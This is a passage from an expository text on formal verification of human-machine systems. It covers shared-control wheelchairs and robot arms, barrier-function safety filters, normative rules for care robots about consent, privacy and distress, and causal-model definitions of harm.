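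The match is encouraging but weak, because it concerns one number that depends on an assumed rating, and Bolton and colleagues say that the true rate for cash machines is unclear. Their model also predicts that users of the safer machine, which returns the card first, leave a card or cash behind 6.4% of the time, compared with 7.3% for the other machine. They concede that these predictions seem high and suggest that the ranking of designs matters more than the exact figures. The predictions also depend on what the modeller includes. For example, the model cannot predict that someone will insert the wrong card unless the task model includes choosing between cards.

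In the 2019 study, Bolton and colleagues modelled how the pilot of an Apache attack helicopter flies to a target, identifies it and asks for clearance to fire. Their 56 checks took 34 hours in total and found 39 errors that could lead the pilot to fire on friendly forces. In one type, the pilot remembers the wrong location and gets clearance for that location instead of the actual target. This matches real incidents, but the group built the task model from the public report that documents those incidents, so the match is not an independent prediction. The other types have no counterpart in accident reports, and the researchers had no helicopter to test them on.

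The 2013 review describes several research groups that turned their formal models into working simulations, had volunteers operate them and checked whether the volunteers followed the task model. The review also recommends using the model checker to find potentially dangerous situations, then putting volunteers in those situations to see what they do. For the Apache, researchers could put pilots in a flight simulator with several stored locations and record which one the pilots read out when asking for clearance.

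## Shared control of wheelchairs, drones and robot arms

Under shared control, a machine may alter a person's commands before acting on them, whereas a medical pump carries out what a nurse enters, even when the entry is a mistake. For example, a wheelchair user steers with a joystick or a brain-computer interface while software corrects the course. The user is part of the controller, so a proof about where the wheelchair goes must account for the user's commands as well as the software's.

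Designers combine the person's commands with the software's by switching or blending. With switching, either the person or the software has full control at any moment. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues note in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) that people usually want to keep as much control as they can, so switching may leave them dissatisfied. Blending gives each side's commands a weight, which can differ from place to place. Switching is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

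### A one-step example

Suppose a wheelchair user's next command leads to a collision with probability 0.3 and the software's command with probability 0.02. The specification allows a risk of 0.1. The wheelchair picks one of the two commands at random and gives the person's command a probability of w. The blended risk is

0.3w + 0.02(1 − w)

and it stays within the limit only if w is at most 0.08/0.28, or about 29%. The wheelchair therefore has to follow the software about seven times in ten.

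This calculation assumes the figure of 0.3 is correct. If the user is tired and the true figure is 0.5, the same weight gives a blended risk of about 0.16, and the guarantee no longer holds, even though the software's command is as safe as before. Cutting the user's weight to about 17% would restore the guarantee, but the software would first have to detect that the user had changed.

### Finding the smallest correction

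A journey has many steps, and a risky command matters more in some places than in others. Cubuktepe and colleagues first model the robot and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. In their wheelchair example, the room is a grid in which a robotic vacuum cleaner moves around, and each state records the positions of both machines. The wheelchair moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and veers to each side with probability 0.15.

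The next step requires the human's strategy, which gives the probability of each command in every state. Nobody could write this down for thousands of states, so volunteers steer through a simulation, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the strategy from their commands. The strategy is probabilistic because people hesitate and interfaces register some commands incorrectly.

The requirement is a formula in probabilistic temporal logic:

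P≥0.7 (¬crash U target)

The formula requires a probability of at least 0.7 that the wheelchair reaches the target without crashing on the way. If the human's strategy falls short, a program searches for a repaired strategy that satisfies the formula and stays as close as possible to the original. It measures closeness by the largest change to the probability of any command in any state. In the one-step example, if a user always gives the risky command, the repair lowers that command's probability from 1 to 0.29, a change of 0.71.

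The program finds the smallest sufficient change by repeated halving. It tests whether a change of at most 0.5 is enough, then tries 0.25 if it is or 0.75 if it is not, and so on. Each test is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. The software's own strategy then follows from the blending equation, where b is the person's weight in a given state:

repaired strategy = b × human strategy + (1 − b) × software strategy

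Designers choose b, the weight given to the human, and set it low where the person is likely to fail. If b is too high, no software strategy can satisfy the formula. In a small example in Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, the highest workable value of b was 0.582.

### The wheelchair and drone studies

Cubuktepe and colleagues tried the method on the wheelchair and on a simulated drone that had to keep visiting three regions while avoiding enemy aircraft and restricted zones. The table compares the results with those of a simpler "greedy" method the group had used before. The wheelchair figures are for one participant's strategy.

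| | Wheelchair | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 3 |
| States in the model | 2,304 | 15,625 |
| Required probability of success | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Probability under the human's strategy | 0.546 | about 0.5 |
| Largest change to the human's strategy | 0.03 | 0.038 |
| Largest change with the greedy method | 0.15 | 0.418 |
| Computing time | 31 s | 749 s |

Changes of 3 or 4 percentage points are enough because the software can make them at every step. Stricter requirements give the operator less control. Raising the drone's required probability to 0.9 increased the largest change to 0.093. When the drone also had to reach its next region within an expected 20 time steps, the largest change rose to 0.598, so in some states the drone hardly followed its operator's habits.

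A required success probability of 0.7 is fine for a demonstration, but it would let a real wheelchair fail on up to three journeys in ten. The models are also small. A 20-by-20 grid with 40,000 states took 28 minutes, and in the 2016 study the computer ran out of memory when the 8-by-8 grid had a second moving obstacle.

Jansen and colleagues had one participant steer the wheelchair again with the software's help. By their calculation, the person's strategy succeeded with probability 0.546, the software's with 0.906 and the blend of the two with 0.747. They observed that the software mostly corrected the participant's deliberately bad choices. The blended strategy avoided a crash in roughly 70% of simulated runs. However, the simulated user followed the inferred strategy, so the simulation could not test whether real users do.

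### A guarantee for one kind of user

The 2016 paper states that its guarantees hold "assuming that the user behaves according to the human strategy". Like the robot arm's theorem, the result is an implication:

user follows the inferred strategy → P(safe arrival) ≥ 0.7

Cubuktepe and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on two weak assumptions about people. It assumes that they give every command in order to satisfy the specification, and that they do not adapt to the assistance. A user who learns that the wheelchair will avoid the vacuum cleaner may stop looking out for it, just as other drivers may come to rely on a cautious self-driving car.

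Commands that someone gave without help are weak evidence of what the same person will do with help, and collecting more of them would not remove this problem. Cubuktepe and colleagues calculate that 1,060 commands are enough to be 99% sure that the inferred strategy's probability of success is within 0.05 of the true one, but this limits only the error from having a small sample.

Software that suits one person may also be unsuitable for another. The group altered the drone operator's strategy by up to 0.5 and ran the method again. The smallest sufficient correction was still about 0.04, but the software's strategy differed from the original by up to 0.506. Each operator would therefore need their own model and software, and perhaps new versions of both as their skills change.

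### Barriers that need no model of the user

A different kind of guarantee holds whatever the person commands. It uses a control barrier function, a number h calculated from the machine's state that is zero or more only in safe states. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) explains the rule that h may lose at most a fixed fraction of its value in each time step. A program called a safety filter passes on any command that obeys this rule and replaces any other with the nearest command that does.

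Suppose a robot is 1 metre from a wall, h is the distance to the wall, and the fraction is a tenth. The robot may move at most 10 centimetres closer in the next step. The limit falls to 9 centimetres and then 8.1 if the user holds the joystick fully forward, so the robot never reaches the wall. For a user who asks for only 5 centimetres per step, the limit has no effect until the robot is half a metre from the wall. If the robot needs time to brake, h must also depend on its speed, as the arm's inequality did.

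The proof does not depend on the user's skill, attention or intentions, but it does require an accurate model of the machine and its obstacles, and there must always be a command that obeys the rule.

In *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025) use a related technique. They calculate in advance a set of states from which some command can always keep the robot inside the set. Their controller then picks the command closest to the user's that keeps the robot there. The safety proof assumes that the robot's dynamics are linear and known and that disturbances stay within a known bound.

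Sixty-six people steered a simulated robot through a maze, with and without this help. With it, they had no collisions, finished faster, reported less workload and felt that the robot followed their actions more accurately. On a real robot arm, the controller guided a 19-millimetre peg through 32-millimetre passages without a collision. The researchers had found the bound on the disturbance, 3 millimetres in either direction, by experiment.

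The participants did adapt to the assistance. One reported choosing shorter and more aggressive routes with it than without it. People who had started with the assistance were slower when they later steered alone, which Chaubey and colleagues interpret as possible reliance. Such adaptation would undermine the wheelchair guarantee, because the inferred strategy would no longer describe the user. The maze guarantee would still hold, although users may be worse off if the assistance fails.

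### Blending two safe commands into a collision

If the user steers left around a pillar directly ahead and the software steers right, both routes are safe, but a controller that averages the two commands drives into the pillar. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, points out that the weighted average of two safe paths can be unsafe, and *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that it can be very hard to predict when this will happen. Cubuktepe and colleagues avoid the problem because their wheelchair picks one command at random instead of averaging, and they verify the blended strategy rather than the user's and the software's strategies separately.

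Many controllers for robot arms average the person's command with the robot's. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) keeps the averaging but then applies a barrier in the inverse kinematics, the calculation that turns a desired hand position into joint angles. Its controller, BarrierIK, searches for joint angles that bring the hand close to the averaged target while every part of the arm satisfies the barrier rule for the nearest obstacles.

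Ten people tested BarrierIK in virtual reality, using handheld controllers to make a seven-joint arm put three cubes in a basket amid clutter. They also tested two other control methods, one that ignored obstacles and one that penalised closeness to them but could trade that penalty against other aims. Participants used each method with and without blended assistance, with five trials in each of the six conditions. A trial failed after three minutes, after more than five collisions, or if a cube fell outside the workspace.

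Success rates were around 80% in most conditions. With the two comparison controllers, adding assistance increased the number of collisions, as expected from the pillar example. BarrierIK had the fewest collisions of the three assisted conditions, but it had even fewer without assistance. Participants were split between preferring assisted BarrierIK and preferring the plain controller without assistance. The differences in their ratings of workload, control and safety were not statistically significant.

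BarrierIK reduces collisions but does not guarantee that none occur. In 40 automatic runs through a shelf-like frame, on a path that deliberately clipped the edges, it averaged 16.8 collisions per run, compared with 19.3 for the cost-based controller and 44.1 for a controller that ignored obstacles. With moving obstacles, it averaged 2.05 collisions, slightly more than the cost-based controller's 1.55, although the arm spent less time in contact. The rule is strict as written, but the program checks it only at separate moments, approximates the geometry and does not estimate how fast obstacles are moving.

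### Guaranteeing that the robot infers the right goal

A barrier can keep a robot arm safe, but to assist the user, the robot must also identify what they are reaching for. Tung, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, prove a condition under which a robot identifies the right object with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They achieve this by moving the objects rather than improving the inference.

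The robot assigns a higher probability to an object being the goal if the hand's path so far would be an efficient way to reach it. For each wrong object, the margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the right object's probability to the wrong one's. The robot chooses correctly if every margin is positive. Noise in the joystick commands makes each margin vary around an average, so that average must be enough standard deviations above zero for the margin to be reliably positive.

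With five objects and a permitted error of 5%, each of the four wrong objects may account for up to 1.25%. Every average margin must then be at least 2.24 standard deviations above zero. A search program rearranges the objects to make the worst margin as large as possible. If the worst margin meets this threshold for every possible goal, the guarantee holds for the whole layout.

Tung and colleagues describe the noise as bounded, but their theorem uses a Gaussian distribution, which has no maximum. The theorem requires the spread of the noise to be known. If a tremor made the noise 50% larger than the designers assumed, a margin of 2.24 standard deviations would shrink to 1.49, and the theorem would allow an error of up to 27% instead of 5%. The theorem also assumes that the user has one fixed goal from a known list, heads straight for it apart from the noise, and never changes course to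 get a better view or because they have second thoughts. The calculation approximates a curved relationship with a straight line, which is accurate only if the noise is small enough.

In simulation, rearranging five objects raised the accuracy from 88% to 100%. With eight objects, no layout that the program found met the condition. For the best of these layouts, the paper reports an accuracy of 54% in its results table but 97% in its text. The simulated user followed the theorem's noise model, and the group has not yet run a study with real users. Real users may also dislike the layouts, because people tend to keep their tea bags together, which makes it hard for the robot to tell which one they want.

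### Specifying how much help is too much

According to the review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), too little autonomy leaves users with a high workload, and too much can erode their sense of control. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) found that people's sense of control did not follow the software's share of the control, so limiting that share may not be a reliable way to prevent overassistance.

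One robot arm uses the operator's joystick input and gaze to infer which of six objects the operator wants, and gradually takes over as it becomes more confident. Twenty people compared it with two other systems and rated their control over the robot from 1 to 7.

| | Time per object | Average share of autonomy | Felt in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over as confidence grows | 4.4 s | 0.68 | 5.65 |
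| Manual until close to a preset target | 11.2 s | 0.23 | 5.80 |
| Helps towards several targets by distance | 24.7 s | not defined | 3.10 |

Perceived control did not differ significantly between the top two systems, although the software had about three times as large a share in one as in the other. The third system sometimes pulled the arm towards the wrong object, and participants found it abrupt. At least in this task, people seem to have minded help that conflicted with their aim more than they minded getting a lot of help.

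Another possible measure is how much the software changes each command. Oh and colleagues tested this with 83 people in a racing simulator. Some drove with a filter that took over completely at the last possible moment, some with a barrier filter that made the smallest sufficient change, and some with no filter. The barrier filter intervened more often, during 30.3% of the driving time compared with 19.7%, but its average change to the controls was 0.184 compared with 0.305. Drivers felt significantly more in control with it than with the last-moment filter. A specification that limited the number of interventions would therefore have favoured the filter that drivers found worse. (The barrier came from a neural network, and Oh and colleagues did not try to prove that it was correct.)

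The measure that Cubuktepe and colleagues use has a different weakness. It counts only the largest change, so altering every command on a journey by 3 percentage points gives the same score as altering a single command by that amount. They suggest alternatives, including one that gives more weight to the situations a user meets most often.

Designers can also place the limits on the software instead of the person. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) responds to accidents such as those of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software repeatedly intervened because of faulty sensor data. It proposes a filter that restricts only the automation, so switching the automation off always satisfies the limits. The paper defines workload as the square of the pilot's control command plus the square of its rate of change. The filter keeps this number within limits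 calculated from a simulated pilot flying without help. In simulations of an F-16, the limits held even when the assistance was unsafe.

This guarantee again depends on a human model, and it assumes that the pilot can fly the aircraft alone. That assumption would not hold for many wheelchair users, who need assistance because they cannot steer safely without it. The formula also measures workload only by movements of the controls, so a pilot who holds the stick still while trying to work out what the autopilot is doing has almost no workload.

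None of these measures depends on why a person gave a command. Suppose a wheelchair user wants to nudge a door open with the footrest. A filter that forbids all contact stops the wheelchair just short of the door, as it would at a wall, and this still counts as the least possible interference by the filter's own measure. To allow the nudge, the software has to infer which contacts the user wants, and commands are imperfect evidence of that. *A Barrier Pair Method for Safe Human-Robot Shared Autonomy* (He, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach with a simulated two-joint arm, inferring the person's aim from past inputs and setting the safety limits accordingly. The barrier keeps the arm within those limits whatever the person does next, but they will be the wrong limits if the inference is wrong.

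## Care robots: rules about consent, privacy and distress

A robot that helps someone put on a coat has to touch them and may see them partly undressed. Designers could limit its force, much as factories do with their robots, but the person also cares about whether they agreed to the help, who can see them, and how the robot responds if they become upset. Two groups of researchers have written formal requirements for such a robot, one starting from a list of hazards and the other from ethical and legal norms.

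### From hazards to temporal logic

Chakraborty and colleagues took 146 requirements in ordinary English and rewrote them in FRET, a NASA tool that translates a restricted form of English into temporal logic. The requirements came from an earlier hazard analysis of dressing, which considered what the user might do wrong at each stage and what would happen if the robot acted too early, too late or not at all. For instance, the robot must stop if it loses track of the user:

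Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped

With shorter names, and X for "at the next moment", FRET's translation is:

G ((¬lost ∧ X lost) → X stopped) ∧ (lost → stopped)

If tracking works at one moment and fails at the next, the robot must be stopped when it fails. The condition at the end covers a robot that starts up without tracking. The formula constrains only the moment of failure, so the robot may then move again while still unable to track the user, unless another requirement forbids it. Writing "whenever" instead of "upon" would give the stricter G (lost → stopped), though few people would notice the difference in the English.

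Another requirement asked the robot to detect potential collisions with a "high level of accuracy", which became a probability of at least 0.9:

P≥1 [G (potential collision → P≥0.9 [detected])]

A robot that misses one potential collision in ten would comply. The figure came from an expert's experience running dressing experiments in a laboratory. "Timely" was defined as 30 seconds in one requirement and as five ticks of the model's clock in another.

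The 146 requirements became 117 distinct formal ones, because different hazards often required the same response. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with the expert. It also exposed a contradiction. The robot must immediately confirm a command that is ambiguous or risky, but it must first use several channels of communication if the spoken command is incomplete or the room is too noisy. It cannot do both when the two situations coincide. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a correction but do not report whether it passed the repeated check. The checker ran out of time on some groups of requirements. It also does not handle probabilities, so it could not test whether the 0.9 probability was compatible with everything else.

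The translation into FRET lost some distinctions. FRET cannot express that a "correct" value must also be valid and accurate. One requirement was that the robot listen for the user while it was talking, and another was that it stop talking when the user spoke. Both became the same formula, which applies only once the robot has detected speech, so a robot with its microphone switched off would satisfy it.

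### Rules with exceptions

The examples in the FRET study mostly concern tracking, collisions, garments and speech. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for writing these five kinds of requirement, abbreviated to SLEEC, as rules. A rule has the form "when trigger then response", and may add a deadline ("within") and exceptions ("unless"). The trigger is an event, such as a request or a fall. Conditions in a rule refer to measures, which are values the robot can look up at any time, such as the room temperature or the user's level of distress.

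One of their rules for a dressing robot governs the curtains. In plain words, it reads:

- when the user asks for the curtains to be opened, open them within 60 seconds
- unless the user is underdressed, in which case refuse within 30 seconds
- unless the user's distress is above medium, in which case open them within 60 seconds

Later exceptions override earlier ones, so the rule has these results:

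| User's clothing | User's distress | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| dressed | low or medium | open the curtains within 60 seconds |
| underdressed | low or medium | refuse within 30 seconds |
| either | high | open the curtains within 60 seconds |

The rule protects the user's privacy until a refusal would upset them too much. People could reasonably disagree with that trade-off, but it is at least explicit.

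Nested exceptions are easy to misread. The paper describes its robot as refusing whenever the user is underdressed or highly distressed. That contradicts the last row of the table, although model checking showed that the design obeys the rule. The rule also covers only requests. The robot opens the curtains after a fall, so it could obey the rule and still expose someone who fell while undressing.

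### How a checker finds a conflict

Without exceptions, the same concerns produce a contradiction. Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues (2023), in *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents*, give two simpler curtain rules:

- when OpenCurtainsRequested then CurtainsOpened within 3 seconds
- when OpenCurtainsRequested and userUndressed then not CurtainsOpened

Their tool turns each rule into a process, a small machine that accepts only the sequences of events the rule permits. It runs the two processes together, so that an event they share can happen only if both allow it. A model checker then searches for a state in which nothing further can happen. In this case, it finds the following run:

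| Step | Event | State of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for the curtains to be opened | three seconds left to open them |
| 2 | The robot reads that the user is undressed | opening them is forbidden |
| 3–5 | Three seconds pass | the deadline arrives |
| 6 | None possible | the curtains may not open, and the clock may not pass the deadline |

No robot could obey both rules in this situation, however well its engineers built it.

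The same check can find conflicts between safety and consent. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) discuss a home-care robot called ALMI in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*. If the smoke alarm sounds, ALMI must call emergency support within two minutes. If it finds someone on the floor, it must call within four minutes, but if the person does not assent, it must not call during those four minutes. These rules conflict if the alarm sounds just as ALMI finds someone on the floor who does not assent.

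Suppose someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The safety rule requires a call by the third minute, but the consent rule forbids one until the fourth. If the alarm sounded three minutes after the fall, the robot could obey both rules by waiting a minute and then calling.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict, because the robot always has some time left to call after the ban ends. However, the shorter ban also applies when there is no smoke, so after one minute the rule no longer stops the robot from calling for help against the person's wishes. An exception for smoke would keep the person's refusal in force for longer, and the paper does give the smoke alarm priority when describing the robot's runtime controls.

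Comparing rules in pairs cannot reveal every problem. An unconscious person cannot assent, so ALMI's consent rule forbids the robot to call for help for the person who needs it most. To find such problems, another tool checks the whole set of rules against lists of what the robot must be able to do and what outcomes it must prevent. The corrected rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot must then be able to tell whether someone is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and using a learned perception system to check for an answer.

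### Who writes the rules

For their 2025 paper, Getir Yaman and colleagues recruited five experts with backgrounds in ethics, law, psychology and engineering. The experts wrote 14 rules for the dressing robot. The researchers had encouraged them to imagine extensions, and eight of the rules relied on abilities the robot did not have. The team added seven rules to test other parts of the language. The checker found three conflicts and six redundancies among the 21 rules, and the experts cut the set to 16. Most of the conflicts arose because experts had used different names for the same ability. The experts also had to replace phrases such as "in a few minutes" with exact times.

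The team then checked the robot's design against the five rules that applied to it and found that it broke one. This rule says that after abandoned dressing, the robot must give the user two minutes to agree to another attempt before it calls for support. The design also required the robot to call for support within one minute of a fall, so if both events happened together, it could not meet both requirements. Model checking revealed the conflict, but a person had to decide how to resolve it. An expert judged the one-minute deadline too strict, so the remedy was to relax it.

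*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger evaluation, covering rules for nine systems, including care robots, a driverless car and a drone that looks for tree disease. It found 62 problems in 233 rules, 31 of them for a dressing robot. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules. All eight co-wrote the paper but did not help develop the checking method. The paper describes none of them as a patient or carer. ALMI's designers did involve potential users and their carers, at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona, when they chose the robot's tasks.

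The evaluations are therefore good evidence that experts can write such rules and that the tools find real mistakes in them, but weak evidence that the rules match what people want when a robot dresses them. The checker can compare the rules only with one another and with the stated purposes, so a rule that every user would resent passes if it is consistent with the rest.

Researchers have also begun to use language models for this work. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) uses them to identify how a system's abilities are related in meaning, then includes these relationships in the consistency check. Calinescu and colleagues describe a 2025 tool that uses a language model to help people understand and resolve the conflicts a checker has found. Both approaches help with rules that people have already written. A model might also draft rules faster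 than five experts can, but someone would still have to decide whether distress should outweigh privacy.

### Patients who get tired

SLEEC rules refer to a person's state at a given moment. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2020) instead models how that state changes over time. In its example, a hospital robot leads a patient down a corridor, and the mission fails if the patient collapses from exhaustion while the robot is moving.

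A formula from ergonomics describes the patient's fatigue on a scale from 0 to 1. For a rested patient who starts walking, it is

fatigue = 1 − e^(−λt)

where t is the time in seconds and λ determines how quickly the patient tires. During rest, fatigue declines along a similar curve. The group set λ to 0.005, which puts fatigue at 78% after five minutes of walking and 99% after 15 minutes, when the patient is effectively exhausted. Both the patient and the robot move at 0.65 metres per second, so the patient can walk about 585 metres without a rest.

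In this model, the robot decides at random when to set off and when to recharge. The patient walks when the robot moves and rests when it stops, so all the unpredictability comes from the robot. A real patient might sit down, turn back or ask a nurse for a wheelchair.

The researchers ran many simulations to estimate the probability of this event within a time limit T:

F≤T (patient exhausted ∧ robot moving)

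This technique, called statistical model checking, produces an estimate, as with the simulated cash machine users. The probability of failure was negligible for the first five minutes and exceeded 90% after two hours. In one simulated run, the patient collapsed after about 5,000 seconds, having just walked for 16 minutes without a break.

These figures come from assumed values, and the group did not compare them with data from real patients. The result for the first five minutes follows almost directly from the choice of λ, since a patient who takes 15 minutes to tire cannot collapse in five. The two-hour result is more informative about the robot than the patient, because it shows that a robot that ignores fatigue will eventually walk someone to exhaustion. The model allows such long walks because its corridor is infinitely long, but few patients need two hours to reach a doctor's office.

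Lestingi and colleagues recommend that the robot monitor the patient's fatigue and stop when it gets too high. It could measure how far the patient has fallen behind, read a heart monitor or use machine learning. All three methods measure something other than fatigue. A patient who pauses to greet a friend also falls behind, and one who is afraid of the robot may have a racing heart.

### When distress is a sensor reading

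The curtain rule has the same difficulty. "Distress above medium" is exact as a condition, since the measure has three levels and the robot compares the current one with "medium". The level itself has to come from somewhere. Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest inferring it from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. The description of a similar robot in the Normative Requirements Repository's *DressAssist (Assisted-Care Dressing)* has machine-learning components detect distress in speech and facial expressions. In the SLEEC language, a measure always returns an answer, and the proof takes that answer as true. What the proof offers the user is therefore an implication:

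G (measured distress = actual distress) → G (the robot follows the rule)

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose an underdressed user asks for the curtains to be opened 1,000 times and is highly distressed 20 of those times. The detector recognises high distress in 90% of those 20 cases and wrongly reports it in 5% of the other 980.

| | Highly distressed | Not highly distressed |
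|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20 | 980 |
| Robot opens the curtains | 18 | 49 |
| Robot refuses | 2 | 931 |

The robot opens the curtains 67 times, and 49 of those times it exposes someone the rule was meant to protect. According to its own readings, it has obeyed the rule all 1,000 times. A model checker would find no violation, and neither would a program that used the same readings to enforce the rule while the robot was running.

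In 2023, Getir Yaman and colleagues left such uncertainty to future work and planned to add probabilities to their language. FRET already supports probabilities, so an engineer could require the robot to detect distress with a probability of at least 0.9, as it must with collisions. To test this, though, someone would have to know when users were actually distressed. Cameras can record collisions, but only users can report how they felt, and some people who need help with dressing have trouble communicating. The requirement would also set no limit on false alarms, which cause most of the errors in the table.

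Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose writing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, which one of the model drivers in UN Regulation 157 also uses. Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true, which suits distress because there is no sharp point at which it becomes "medium". But a fuzzy rule still needs a number from the sensors, and that number will be wrong if the robot misreads the person's face.

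Calinescu and colleagues call such substitutes proxies. To respect a user's autonomy, ALMI asks for assent and uses voice recognition to determine whether the user gave it. The software may mishear the answer, and even a correctly heard answer may not express what the user wants. ALMI is intended for people with mild cognitive impairments, who might say yes without understanding the question. Designers also have to decide how long a yes remains valid. Calinescu and colleagues note that consent may need renewing only after days or weeks, whereas a robot updates its readings many times a second. They list this mismatch as an open problem, along with the computing power needed to infer what users intend. Under Calinescu and colleagues' process, engineers should cancel the robot if they cannot build an ability that the rules depend on.

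## Harm, deception and manipulation: definitions in causal models

Distress is a state that a person is in at a particular moment, even if a sensor can misread it. Harm, deception and manipulation also depend on why something happened. A patient who dies after taking a drug may have died because of it or in spite of it, and the medical record may look the same in both cases. A formula such as G (touch → stopped) describes what happens in a run, but not what would have happened if the machine had acted differently.

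Researchers have therefore tried to define these concepts in causal models. In such a model, an equation calculates each variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors that the model does not explain. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, draw a diagram with four variables: the context X, such as a patient's medical history; the agent's action A; the outcome Y; and the utility U, a number representing how good the result is for the person affected. Arrows run from X to the other three, from A to Y and U, and from Y to U.

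To predict a drug's effect, a researcher sets A to "drug", regardless of what the doctor would have chosen, and recalculates Y. This is an intervention, and a randomised trial can measure its average result. A counterfactual question might be whether a patient who took the drug and died would have survived without it. To answer it, the researcher works out which background factors fit that history, keeps them fixed, sets A to "no drug" and recalculates Y. No trial can measure this directly, because nobody can observe the same patient with and without the drug.

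### Harm as a shortfall against a default

According to the most widely accepted philosophical definition, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues turn this into a number by comparing the actual utility with the utility after a default action, such as giving no treatment:

harm = average of max(0, U after default action − U after actual action)

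The average covers all the background factors that fit the evidence. The formula ignores cases in which the default would have been worse, so one patient's gain cannot cancel out another's loss.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients.

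| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would recover with or without it | 500 | 400 |
| Recover because of it | 300 | 400 |
| Would die with or without it | 200 | 100 |
| Die because of it | 0 | 100 |
| Total who recover | 800 | 800 |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent that maximises survival is indifferent between the two, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

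The figure of 0.1 depends on the allergy being equally common among patients who would recover untreated and those who would not. A trial of either treatment would show only that 50% of patients survive without it and 80% with it. Those results are compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.2, so telling the treatments apart requires knowing how they work.

To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract the harm, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the agent's utility. They tried this on a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole. With a weight of 100, the best daily dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams. A lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's effect by only 2%.

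Richens and colleagues prove that adjusting the agent's score, for instance by deducting extra points when a patient dies after treatment 2, cannot reliably replace counterfactuals. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the context, the action and the outcome. They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and causes less expected harm. Suppose there is a default action and at least two others, and no action's worst result is as good as another's best. Then for every factual objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which a strictly harmful policy gets the best score, even if the agent retrains. For example, in a population where treatment 1 caused the allergic reaction and treatment 2 was harmless, the extra deduction would steer the agent towards treatment 1.

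The theorem shows that such a change exists, but it does not show that the change is likely. An agent that maximises the penalised utility never chooses a strictly harmful action, but this guarantee requires a correct causal model of the new situation.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that minimising counterfactual harm can lead doctors in a circle. They imagine three ways to treat latent tuberculosis:

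| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis | 1/2 recover, with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multiple drug-resistant tuberculosis | 1/6 recover, without side effects |

At least half of the patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A hospital that started with no treatment and twice switched to the less harmful option would end up with weak antibiotics, although at least two thirds of its patients would do better with no treatment.

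This circle arises because the method counts patients regardless of how much each one loses, and because the baseline changes after every switch. Richens and colleagues' formula includes the size of the loss. With a fixed default, it gives each treatment a single score, so it cannot produce a circle. Sawant and Stensrud would instead compare expected utilities, which trials can estimate, but that method cannot distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2.

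### When the harm would have happened anyway

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case in which simple counterfactual comparison fails. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack had not, so by the simple comparison the heart attack did him no harm.

They solve this by holding some of the actual facts fixed while changing others. In their model, Batman dies if his heart stops or if the cannonball kills him, and it can kill him only if his heart is still beating. The cannonball did not actually kill him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Under their definition, an event harms someone if it caused the outcome in this sense, an alternative would have caused a better one, and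 the utility of the actual outcome is below a default level.

Richens and colleagues handle cases where the loss would have happened anyway by measuring harm along selected causal paths. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. Ignoring the path through Eve's decision gives the expected answer, that Alice harmed Bob. Beckers and colleagues object that nobody has explained how to select the paths, so a modeller can choose whichever paths give the result they want.

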